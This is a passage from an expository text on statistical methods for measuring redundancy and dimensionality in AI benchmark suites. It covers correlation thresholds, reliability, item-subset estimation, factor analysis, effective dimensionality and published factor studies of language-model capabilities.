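There is no statistical rule for how strongly two tests must agree before they count as one. Sha and Zhao advise that a new benchmark should have no correlation above 0.7 with existing ones, and treat anything above 0.9 as outright redundancy. These are sensible working rules, but the count depends on the threshold. In the selection by Shi and colleagues, a threshold of 0.7 gave twelve independent benchmarks, but the same benchmarks and scores would have given eight at 0.6 and six at 0.5. An evaluator can report the counts at several thresholds, since a count that barely changes is more believable.

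Saturation is a separate problem. Suppose all the models in a matrix have true success rates between 97% and 99% on a certain kind of problem. On a test with 100 such problems, chance typically moves a model's score by about 1.4 points, so the models' order is mostly luck. The test will then correlate weakly with the other tests, so the procedure will treat it as distinct.

This may have happened with StrongReject, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, which is one of the twelve benchmarks that Shi and colleagues' procedure selected. The average score on it was 92%, and all 16 configurations got the same result on about half of the 150 prompts. Shi and colleagues also hid half of the scores in their matrix and predicted them from the rest. By that measure, StrongReject was one of the eight most redundant benchmarks, with a typical error of three percentage points. BFCL and Reasoning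 Gym, a set of generated puzzles, were also among both the twelve selected benchmarks and the eight most redundant.

Both results can be correct. When nearly every model scores around 92%, guessing 92% predicts the next score closely, but the small differences that determine the ranking are close to random. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether refusing harmful requests is a separate ability.

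Noise affects unsaturated tests too. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between models instead of chance. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how unreliability weakens correlations, and *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) states the relation as

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

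Suppose two tests measure almost the same skill, with a true correlation of 0.9, and each has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation will be $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.54$. An evaluator who requires a correlation of 0.7 to call two tests redundant would count two skills. Even two tests of exactly the same skill would reach only 0.6, so no pair of tests this noisy could be expected to count as redundant.

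The invented suite of eighteen word problems, a handwriting task and a chess task can therefore produce different counts with the same threshold of 0.7. If every task is perfectly reliable and the three skills are unrelated, clustering gives the right answer, three. If better-funded developers lead on everything and the three skills correlate at 0.8, all twenty tasks form a single group. If each task has a reliability of 0.6, the word problems correlate at only 0.6 with one another and the suite appears to contain twenty skills.

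Greedy selection is especially sensitive to noise because it favors tests that correlate weakly with the others, and short, noisy tests tend to do so. The three smallest of the 54 benchmarks in the agent suite have five, eight and ten tasks, and the procedure's twelve picks include all three. This would happen less than 1% of the time if selection were unrelated to size. The first pick was CodePDE, which has five tasks on solving differential equations. It may measure something unusual, but five tasks are too few to tell.

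Evaluators can estimate a test's reliability by splitting its items into two random halves and correlating the models' scores on them. If the halves correlate at $h$, the full test's reliability is approximately $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.43 implies a reliability of about 0.6. Spearman's formula then estimates the true correlation between two tests by dividing their observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

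*Measured or Real?* (2026) explains that this correction assumes the two tests have independent errors and breaks down when an estimated reliability is near zero. In one comparison of two measures computed for training images, the correction gave impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, for 70 of 100 image classes. The errors are not independent if, for example, the same faulty automatic grader marks both tests and favors one model's writing style. The tests will then seem more alike than they are, and dividing by reliability will make this worse.

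Low correlation can also come from questions that do not belong in a test. Zhang and colleagues' third level of analysis compares benchmarks within one field, and there they examined four visual mathematics benchmarks across 37 models. MathVista agreed least with the others, but 30% to 40% of its questions were about subjects such as reading charts and general image content. When they removed these general questions, MathVista's correlations with the other benchmarks rose significantly. An evaluator who looked only at the original correlations might have kept MathVista as a test of a distinct kind of mathematics.

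### What short versions of benchmarks show

Researchers also use redundancy to make testing cheaper, by running a model on a few items and estimating its full score. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on this and cites evidence that, on several well-known benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the items can give results close to those from the full set. tinyBenchmarks, an influential method, groups items that earlier models tended to pass or fail together, tests a new model on one representative item from each group, and weights the results.

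The metabench paper uses item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It analyzed the answers of more than 5,000 models to 28,632 items from six benchmarks, and reconstructed the full scores from under 3% of the items.

A short version's accuracy is weak evidence that its items are the ones that matter, because later work found that random samples can be about as accurate. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared several methods with random selection on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, with 10% of the items, tinyBenchmarks missed the full score by an average of 3.26 percentage points and a random sample missed it by 3.17.

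Random samples occasionally produce large errors because models tend to pass and fail the same items, so an easy sample raises all their scores at once. Ling and colleagues' own method, BestRand, reduces this risk by drawing many random samples and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool. This lowered the average error in the same comparison to 2.67 points. Raising every model's score equally would not change their ranking, which helps explain why rankings are easier to recover than scores. In Zhang and colleagues' study of individual items, half of a typical benchmark was enough to reproduce the ranking almost exactly, but predicting the scores to a similar standard took more than 90% of the items.

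The number of tasks needed to reproduce a benchmark's ranking gives some indication of how redundant its tasks are. Sha and Zhao could closely reproduce BFCL's ranking with 8% of its tasks, but needed 56% for BigCodeBench. Such figures can also overstate how well a method works. Shi and colleagues found that three tasks per benchmark recovered the ranking with an average correlation of 0.92, but they chose the tasks using results from the same 16 configurations they then ranked.

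A short version of a suite can rank models much as the full suite does and still leave out whole types of task. An evaluator who draws five of the invented suite's twenty tasks at random has a 55% chance of getting only word problems. The ranking would still be close to the full suite's, because eighteen of the twenty tasks are word problems, but the short version would contain no handwriting or chess. These gaps don't show up in average scores as long as new models resemble the old ones. If a developer then trained a model heavily on arithmetic alone, the short version would overestimate its score on the full suite. In their survey, Ling and colleagues identify this as the main risk of estimating some benchmarks from others, because relations learned from past models may not hold for new ones. They recommend checking each method on models not used to build it, and running the full test wherever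 the estimates prove unreliable.

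## Counting independent dimensions in a score matrix

Clustering puts each test in exactly one group, but many tests draw on more than one ability. Repairing software, for example, takes both programming skill and the ability to follow long documents. Principal component analysis and factor analysis look for a small number of dimensions that account for the correlations between tests, and they let each test depend on several dimensions to different degrees.

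### Spearman's general factor

By the start of the twentieth century, psychologists had reported considerable correlations between quite different mental abilities. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, concluded that all these abilities must have a common element. In modern notation, a person's standardized score on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + s_i,$$

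where $g$ is the person's general ability and $s_i$ is everything specific to that test, including luck on the day. The number $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the test depends on $g$. If the specific parts are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* gives an example of six tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two tests correlate at $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and the last two at $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. The six loadings therefore reproduce all fifteen correlations. A general factor is a latent factor, such as $g$, on which almost all the tests load in the same direction.

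### Components, factors and rotation

Principal component analysis treats each model as a point, with one axis for its standardized score on each test, and assumes no theory about hidden causes. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Each later component is the direction with the most spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, and there are as many components as tests. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) along each component is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Standardizing gives every test a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of $k$ tests add up to $k$.

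The correlation matrix of two tests with a positive correlation of $r$ has eigenvalues of $1+r$ and $1-r$. The ranks of BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96, so the eigenvalues are 1.96 and 0.04, and 98% of the variation lies along a single direction. The six tests in the textbook example have eigenvalues of 3.16, 0.82, 0.72, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.26, so the first component accounts for about 53% of the variation.

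A test's loading on a component is the correlation between the two. In the example, the weakest test has a loading of 0.50 on the first component, although its true loading on the general factor is 0.40. The component loading is too high because components account for all of a test's variance, including the part it doesn't share with the other tests.

Factor analysis is designed to exclude the variance unique to each test. One version replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with an estimate of the variance that the test shares with the others. It extracts components from this reduced matrix, uses them to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This recovers the six original loadings exactly.

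A component is a weighted sum of the scores, while a factor is a supposed cause of them. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* points out that adding tests to a suite therefore changes the old tests' loadings on components, but should not change their loadings on factors if the factor model is correct. The difference is small when many tests measure each factor.

Analysts usually rotate the factors afterwards to make them easier to interpret. The chapter's example uses eight body measurements from 305 people. Four of the measurements are below.

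| Measurement | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | −0.24 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Arm span | 0.87 | −0.36 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Chest girth | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Chest width | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Before rotation, the first factor is overall size and the second separates tall people from broad ones. After rotation, the two factors are roughly lankiness and stockiness. Both versions fit the data equally well. If the analyst lets the factors correlate, lankiness and stockiness have a correlation of 0.46, which the analyst could attribute to a general factor of size. So whether an analyst finds a general factor or several separate ones in a suite can partly depend on the choice of rotation.

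### How many factors to keep

More factors always fit the data better, so analysts need a rule for when to stop adding them. Such rules are easy to invent, and the most popular one is named after Henry Kaiser.

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a component should explain at least as much as a single test. But some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance even when the tests are unrelated. According to *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, the rule tends to keep about one component for every three tests, whatever the true number of factors.

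Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, corrects for chance. The analyst generates many random datasets with as many test-takers and tests as the real data, and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then compares the real and random eigenvalues in order, from largest to smallest, and counts one dimension for each real eigenvalue that exceeds its random counterpart, stopping at the first that doesn't.

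*Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge* applied this method to an 84-item questionnaire about cultural competence that 204 people had answered. Counting every eigenvalue above 1 would give at least ten factors, but only four eigenvalues exceeded the 95th percentile of the random ones. The fifth was 2.220, which fell between the random average of 2.209 and the 95th percentile of 2.274. Some analysts use the random average as the threshold, which would give six factors.

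Other rules rely on how well the factors fit. With a chi-square test, the analyst adds factors until the remaining correlations are small enough to be due to chance. With more test-takers, the test can detect smaller remaining correlations, so it finds more factors. Fit indices such as BIC subtract a penalty for each extra factor. In the scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues in order and looks for the point where a steep drop levels off, which can be a matter of judgment. On a classic set of 24 mental tests, the plot supports either one factor or four.

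A newer approach chooses the number of factors that best predicts data left out of the analysis. Haslbeck, in *Selecting the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, demonstrates it on 19 of those 24 mental tests, with scores from 301 people. The procedure divides the people into ten groups and fits models with one to ten factors to nine of the groups. It then uses each model to predict the score of each person in the remaining group on each test from that person's scores on the other tests. After each group has been left out once, the model with four factors has the smallest error. In simulations, *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024) found this approach slightly more accurate on average than parallel analysis and the usual fit indices.

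These rules give different counts partly because they use different criteria for which factors to count. Real data often contain a few large factors and many tiny ones. A tiny factor can be statistically detectable in a big sample but too weak to improve predictions or show clearly on a scree plot.

The number of test-takers matters too. *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* suggests that 60 to 100 test-takers can be enough when each factor has many tests and the tests have little noise, but that even 400 may not be enough when factors have few tests. AI evaluators rarely have 400 models to test, and single pass/fail items are noisy.

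### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality (ED) summarizes the eigenvalues without a stopping rule. If the eigenvalues are $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_k$, then

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum \ell_i\right)^2}{\sum \ell_i^2}.$$

Physicists call this quantity the participation ratio. ED is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 5 if it is spread equally over five directions. ED can take fractional values because a direction with little variation adds less than a full unit.

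The formula is easy to work out for $k$ tests that all have the same correlation $r$ with one another. The eigenvalues add up to $k$, so the top of the fraction is $k^2$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix. There are $k$ ones on the diagonal and $k(k-1)$ entries equal to $r$ elsewhere, so

$$\text{ED} = \frac{k^2}{k + k(k-1)r^2} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r^2}.$$

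For six tests with a pairwise correlation of 0.7, ED is $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.49) = 6/3.45$, or about 1.7. ED approaches $1/r^2$ as the number of tests grows, so even a thousand tests with the same correlation would have an ED of only about 2.

ED does not count skills, so an ED of 1.7 does not mean "about two skills". The six tests in the textbook example depend on a single general factor, but their ED is 3.0 because each test also has a specific part, some of which may be luck, and these parts spread the variation over more directions.

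Repetition has the opposite effect. Suppose the eighteen word problems in the invented suite are exact clones, and that arithmetic, handwriting and chess are unrelated. The eigenvalues are 18, 1 and 1, and the other seventeen are zero. Therefore

$$\text{ED} = \frac{20^2}{18^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = \frac{400}{326} \approx 1.2.$$

The suite tests three skills. Its ED would be exactly 3 with only one word problem, but it falls to 2.7 with two and 1.8 with five. Each extra clone lowers the ED because it makes the handwriting and chess tasks a smaller share of the total variation.

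Noise can hide this effect. If each word problem has a reliability of 0.6, ED rises to 3.1, which looks right only by coincidence. At a reliability of 0.3, ED is 8.4.

A matrix's rank is the number of its eigenvalues above zero. In the noiseless suite the rank is 3, the correct count, but any noise makes all twenty eigenvalues positive, so the rank is of little use with real scores. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as a softer lower bound on the rank. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) applies the ED formula to correlations between benchmarks and also defines a corrected version that uses only the eigenvalues it classifies as signal.

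Factor analysis also gives too low a count. Handwriting and chess each appear in only one task and correlate with nothing else, so factor analysis treats them as task-specific variation, as it would luck. Kaiser's rule gives one factor because only one eigenvalue is above 1. A skill generally has to be tested by several tasks to appear as a factor.

### Bloated specifics

Giving a skill several tests creates a different problem. Raymond Cattell, the psychologist who devised the scree test, used the term "bloated specific" for a factor that appears because a questionnaire asks nearly the same question many times. *Exploratory Graph Analysis of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* gives the example of "I like attending social events" and "I like going to parties." Both are meant to measure extraversion, but they are so similar that they can form a minor factor of their own, liking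 parties.

Adding duplicate tests can raise one estimate of the number of dimensions and lower another, even though the models are the same and the duplicates measure nothing new. Suppose six tests all correlate at 0.5 because of one general ability. One eigenvalue is 3.5 and the other five are 0.5, so Kaiser's rule gives one factor, and ED is 2.7. Adding five exact copies of one test changes the two largest eigenvalues to 7.6 and 1.4, so Kaiser's rule gives two factors, while ED falls to 2.0.

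Psychologists have seen this with real questionnaires. *Self-pathology, the five-factor model, and bloated specific factors* (2016) reports three studies of 1,553 people in total. Some earlier research had suggested that problems with the sense of self fall outside the five standard dimensions of personality. These problems formed a separate factor when the analysis included all 15 scales measuring them, but joined neuroticism, one of the five, when it included only some of the scales. A follow-up, *Maladaptive Variants of Adaptive Traits and Bloated Specific Factors* (2018), tried to create such factors by over-representing one narrow trait at a time, and succeeded in 23 of 25 cases.

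AI suites can easily have the same imbalance, because developers write many tests for whatever is popular. If a suite has fifteen benchmarks for repairing software and one for each other kind of work, a "software repair factor" may partly reflect what people chose to test. The 2018 study recommends balancing the number of scales for each construct. This is sensible, but evaluators must then decide in advance which tests belong together, something they hoped to learn from the analysis.

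A test can be highly reliable and still cover only a small part of its intended subject. Boyle warns in *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?* that strong agreement between a scale's items may mean that they are redundant. For example, the two halves of a test made of rephrased questions will agree very well.

### ED across 22 benchmarks

Sha and Zhao computed ED for 22 benchmarks in eight domains, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. For most benchmarks, they started with a table of passes and failures, subtracted each task's average pass rate, and applied the ED formula to the result. Subtracting the averages removes differences in average difficulty but, unlike standardizing, gives more weight to tasks on which the models are evenly split.

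| Benchmark | Tasks × models | ED | ED corrected for pass/fail data | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (complete) | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | about 16 | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | about 4 | 34.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | about 4 | 36.4% |
| LiveBench | 494 × 195 | 5.9 | about 3 | 33.5% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | about 1 | 75.6% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | about 1 | 81.0% |

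The leaderboard's six benchmarks have an ED of 1.7, almost exactly what the formula gives for six tests that correlate at 0.7. This is good evidence that the six scores overlap heavily across these models. When Sha and Zhao removed one benchmark at a time, removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed ED the most, by 0.30. Removing MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02.

They then divide 1.7 by six and conclude that only 28% of the scores carry independent information. I wouldn't read the ratio that way, because the same calculation gives 6% for the invented suite of exact clones, where three of the twenty tasks, or 15%, are distinct.

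The paper's main table gives the first component's share of the variation in SWE-bench Verified as 34.4%, but a later section gives it as 50.5%. The main table is more believable, because ED cannot exceed $1/p^2$, where $p$ is that share. At 50.5%, ED could be at most 3.9, but the paper reports 7.9. Several entries in the paper's reference list also have placeholder numbers.

The paper reports three EDs for MMLU-Pro, but these are easier to reconcile. Its fourteen subject scores have an ED of 1.1, which matches the formula for fourteen tests with an average correlation of 0.95. Its individual questions have an ED of 6.8 across 47 models and 20.8 across a separate set of 118. Averaging hundreds of questions into one subject score cancels much of the luck on each question, along with any real differences between questions in the same subject. The ED of subject scores is therefore not comparable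 to the ED of questions, even for the same benchmark.

### Corrections for matrix shape and pass/fail data

The difference between 6.8 and 20.8 is mostly due to the number of models. ED cannot exceed the number of rows or columns in the matrix, whichever is smaller. GAIA, a test of general-purpose agents, appears in the survey as three difficulty levels, so its ED could not be above 3 even with 3,098 models. For completely random results on $T$ tasks and $N$ models, ED is approximately

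$$\text{ED}_{\text{random}} = \frac{TN}{T+N}.$$

This gives an ED of about 47 for the smaller MMLU-Pro matrix and 117 for the larger one. The observed values are 15% and 18% of those figures, so the two results are similar relative to chance. SWE-bench Verified has 7.5% of the ED of random data, and BigCodeBench has 21%.

Sha and Zhao also cut several benchmarks to 300 tasks and 50 models each. BigCodeBench's ED fell from 28.9 to 19.7, while SWE-bench Verified's fell only from 7.9 to 7.5 and BFCL's stayed at 1.5. The benchmarks' order by ED did not change. Comparisons of ED between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than any single value, at least when the matrices have the same shape.

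A subtler problem with pass/fail data is that easy items may form one factor and hard items another, because items of similar difficulty can correlate much more strongly than items of very different difficulty. If 96% of models pass one item and only 4% pass another, the correlation between the two items cannot exceed about 0.04, even if every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one.

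*Constructs, Components, and Factor models* shows that differences in item difficulty can produce spurious factors, using simulated answers from 1,000 people to nine items. All nine items depend equally on one ability, but their pass rates range from 96% down to 4%. Parallel analysis finds two factors, one for the six easier items and one for the three hardest. *Risky Business* warns that when this happens with real surveys, researchers are likely to give each spurious factor its own name and meaning.

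The usual remedy is the tetrachoric correlation. It treats each pass or fail as the result of a hidden continuous performance falling above or below a cutoff, and estimates how strongly the hidden performances correlate. This reduces the two factors to one in the nine-item example and roughly halves ED in the survey of benchmarks.

Tetrachoric correlations are not always an improvement. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, found that ordinary correlations were better for choosing the number of factors in pass/fail data simulated with a few major factors and many minor ones. An evaluator could reasonably compute both types and distrust any factor that appears with only one.

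Halving ED may also be too small a correction. When Sha and Zhao simulated pass/fail results with a known number of abilities, from one to twenty, ED overestimated the number by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest error when there were few abilities. Parallel analysis was more accurate. The methods disagree considerably on real benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ED | Parallel analysis | Kaiser's rule |
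|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

BFCL is the only benchmark whose ED is lower than the result of parallel analysis. ED can be too low when one skill dominates a benchmark, as the clones in the invented suite show. It is therefore not always an upper bound on a benchmark's breadth, although Sha and Zhao describe it as one. Clustering BFCL's categories gave another number, seven.

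### How much of BigCodeBench's variety is real

BigCodeBench tests practical programming with common software libraries, and it has by far the highest ED in the survey. To check how much of this variety could be chance, Sha and Zhao shuffled the results 100 times to break the links between tasks, then compared the real components with the shuffled ones. Only eight components exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled data. The first was twelve times its chance level, but the eighth was only 3% above its own.

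They then split the models into random halves 50 times and checked whether both halves produced the same components. Average agreement was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 for every later one. They conclude that two or three dimensions are reproducible, though these figures strongly support only the first. Three components were enough to reproduce the ranking of models almost perfectly.

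A single shared skill plus noise could produce an ED as high as BigCodeBench's 29, so the shuffling test is evidence that the benchmark measures more than one thing, but the ED is not. The average absolute correlation between two BigCodeBench tasks is 0.13. If every pair of the 1,140 tasks correlated at 0.13 because of one general programming ability, the formula would give an ED of 56, or roughly 40 after allowing for chance correlations among only 153 models. The first component would account for about 13% of the variation, not far from the observed 16.5%.

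Task topic explains little of the variety. A sample of 100 tasks that all use pandas, a library for handling tables of data, had an ED of about 18, and a sample from seven libraries had an ED of about 19. When Sha and Zhao instead chose the 100 tasks with the most similar results across models, ED fell to about 10. Shared libraries, differences in difficulty and the length of solutions together explained only 10.6% of the variation in how strongly pairs of tasks correlate.

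Sha and Zhao attribute the remaining 89% to the logical structure of the tasks, such as the kind of algorithm each one needs. That is plausible, but they did not measure logical structure, and much of that 89% could be noise. Their experiment does show that spreading tasks over more libraries would be a poor way to broaden this benchmark.

They also tested whether the number of advertised categories predicts ED. Across twelve benchmarks they report a rank correlation of −0.04, which becomes +0.96 when they leave out BigCodeBench. This comparison is best ignored, because the two figures cannot both be right unless many benchmarks are tied. Without ties, adding one benchmark to the other eleven could not lower a rank correlation of 0.96 below about 0.5.

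Even a component that replicates may reflect differences between the models more than differences between the tasks. BigCodeBench's second component mostly separates models specialized in code from general-purpose ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the second component separates pre-2025 agents from later ones with an AUROC of 0.97. An evaluator who analyzed only the later agents might not find that component, even with the same 500 tasks.

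## What factor studies of AI capability have found, and why they disagree

Since 2023, researchers have applied these methods to tables of AI capability scores. Their answers range from one factor to eight.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language tests. The models had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model and the usual measure of its size. Using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, the researchers arrived at three factors, which they allowed to correlate. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three accounted for 82% of the variation in the results.

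Models that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modeling (−0.50), which is some reason to treat the factors as separate. But the three-factor model fit the data poorly, with a score of 0.70 on an index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90. A second method, better suited to small samples, also gave three factors.

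A few unusual models strongly influence these factors. The two largest InstructGPT models, early OpenAI systems trained to follow instructions, scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for 78% of the variation in the published reasoning scores. The smallest InstructGPT model scored −4.00 on the language modeling factor and accounts for 56% of the variation in those scores. The reasoning factor may therefore partly reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with two models.

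Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found something much closer to Spearman's general factor. The final 2024 version covers 591 models from a public leaderboard and 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests given to people. They expected to find four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, but that structure did not fit the data. The structure that did fit has a general factor, which accounts for 65.6% of the variation, and a weaker factor shared by tests of knowledge and reading.

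Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used consist of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests among those nine correlate with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. They acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor.

### Analyses from 2025 and 2026

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They interpret these as skills, including understanding long documents, answering specialist questions and graduate-level reasoning. Their method treats the skills as uncorrelated, so it divides any general ability among the eight factors instead of showing it separately. They also chose the number of factors partly by Kaiser's rule, which tends to keep too many.

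The eight factors are fairly stable. All of them reappeared when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, and they barely changed when any one task was left out. But some factors are only weakly tied to their tasks. For example, the highest loading of any task on "social and ethical judgment" is only 0.38. Dividing the scores into skills did not help predict which models people prefer overall. Across 13 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers, the average of the eight skill scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the models' ratings, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores.

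Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. To see what the single score leaves out, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and all the benchmarks listed for it have positive weights. The second component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Models score high on it if they are relatively good at operating computers and office tasks, and relatively bad at video, visual puzzles and the hardest FrontierMath problems.

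The five models with the highest scores on this second component are all Claude models, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The five with the lowest scores are all from OpenAI, so the component could equally reflect a difference in the two companies' priorities.

In a March 2026 paper, Haznitrama and colleagues analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation. Loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, so the factor is closely tied to tests of science, programming, mathematics and tool use.

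Krakauer, writing in April 2026, collected results for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation in their scores. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so Krakauer also subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict. After that, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation.

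Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened since developers began building specialized reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounts for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm the change. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the first component would account for about 60% of the variation among four models by chance. The drop from 92% to 80% has slightly better support, but seven and eight models are also very small samples.

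The Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (February 2026) argues that earlier factor studies often mistook model size for an ability. Its own approach treats size as a known influence on several abilities, which then influence the scores. When the thesis applied this approach to Open LLM Leaderboard results, the dominant factor disappeared.

The most recent analysis, from around the start of September 2026, extends Epoch's index from one ability to four. These roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The analysis covers newer models than the others do, including Claude Fable 5, but not those released later in the autumn. It also includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

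| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 language tasks | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors, 82% in total |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, mostly from MMLU | Factor analysis | General factor, 66%, and one weaker factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis | Eight uncorrelated factors |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | Principal components | First component about 50%, second borderline |
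| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components | First component 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| *Quantifying construct validity* | Open LLM Leaderboard | Subtests of BBH | Factor model that includes size | No dominant factor |
| Four-ability extension of Epoch's index | Models and nine human groups | Wide mix of benchmarks | Item response theory | Four abilities |

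The percentages are only roughly comparable, because a component also absorbs variation that is specific to one test.

### How differences in size create a general factor

Larger models tend to do better on almost any test, which is enough to make two tests correlate strongly even if the skills they measure have nothing else in common.

| Model size | Scores on A and B for the four models |
|---|---|
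| Small | (10, 10), (10, 30), (30, 10), (30, 30) |
| Medium | (40, 40), (40, 60), (60, 40), (60, 60) |
| Large | (70, 70), (70, 90), (90, 70), (90, 90) |

Among models of the same size, a high score on A says nothing about the score on B, so the correlation is exactly zero. Across all twelve models it is 0.86. The average scores of the three sizes are 20, 50 and 80, which have a variance of 600, and the variance within each size is 100. The correlation is therefore

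$$r = \frac{600}{600+100} \approx 0.86.$$

If the averages were 45, 50 and 55 instead, the variance between sizes would be about 17 and the correlation only 0.14. The skills would be as unrelated as before, but an evaluator would probably report one ability from the first set of models and two from the second.

Something similar may have happened with the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling, while reasoning and language modeling correlated at 0.22. All three factors also rise with the logarithm of model size, and holding size constant reduces these correlations to about 0.25, 0.14 and −0.04. With 29 models the exact values are uncertain, but most of the correlation between the factors could be due to size.

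Model size explains less of the general factor in the larger study, by Ilić and Gignac. The correlation between parameter count and the general factor is 0.54, so a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 29% of the differences between models on that factor. However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, because two models with seven billion parameters can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

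An ordinary factor analysis uses only the scores, so anything that raises them all appears as a general factor. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity* addresses this by including each model's size in the analysis. The resulting statistical model fit better on measures that penalize complexity, and its ability estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from size). This is good evidence that separating size from ability is useful, but it does not mean that the general factor was an illusion, because larger models are better at many things.

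### One skill or two: MATH and MuSR

Results can depend on the choice of models. The clearest case is the correlation between MATH and MuSR, the two benchmarks mentioned at the start, which is about 0.5 on the full Open LLM Leaderboard but −0.64 in a subset of 188 models. Sha and Zhao resampled the models in the subset and got a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.54, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

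An evaluator with the full leaderboard could reasonably treat the two benchmarks as partly measuring one ability. With the subset, the same evaluator would conclude that they measure two abilities and that models good at one tend to be bad at the other. It would also matter for a combined score. If two tests have a correlation of $\rho$, no weighted average of them can have a correlation with both that is higher than

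$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

This gives 0.87 for the full leaderboard, where an average would represent both tests well, and 0.42 for the subset, where any average would represent at least one of them poorly.

Sha and Zhao mostly attribute the reversal to model size. This is possible in principle. In the example with twelve models, suppose the correlation within each size were −0.64 instead of zero. Then a variance of 228 between the sizes would be enough to produce an overall correlation of 0.5:

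$$r = \frac{228-64}{228+100} = 0.5.$$

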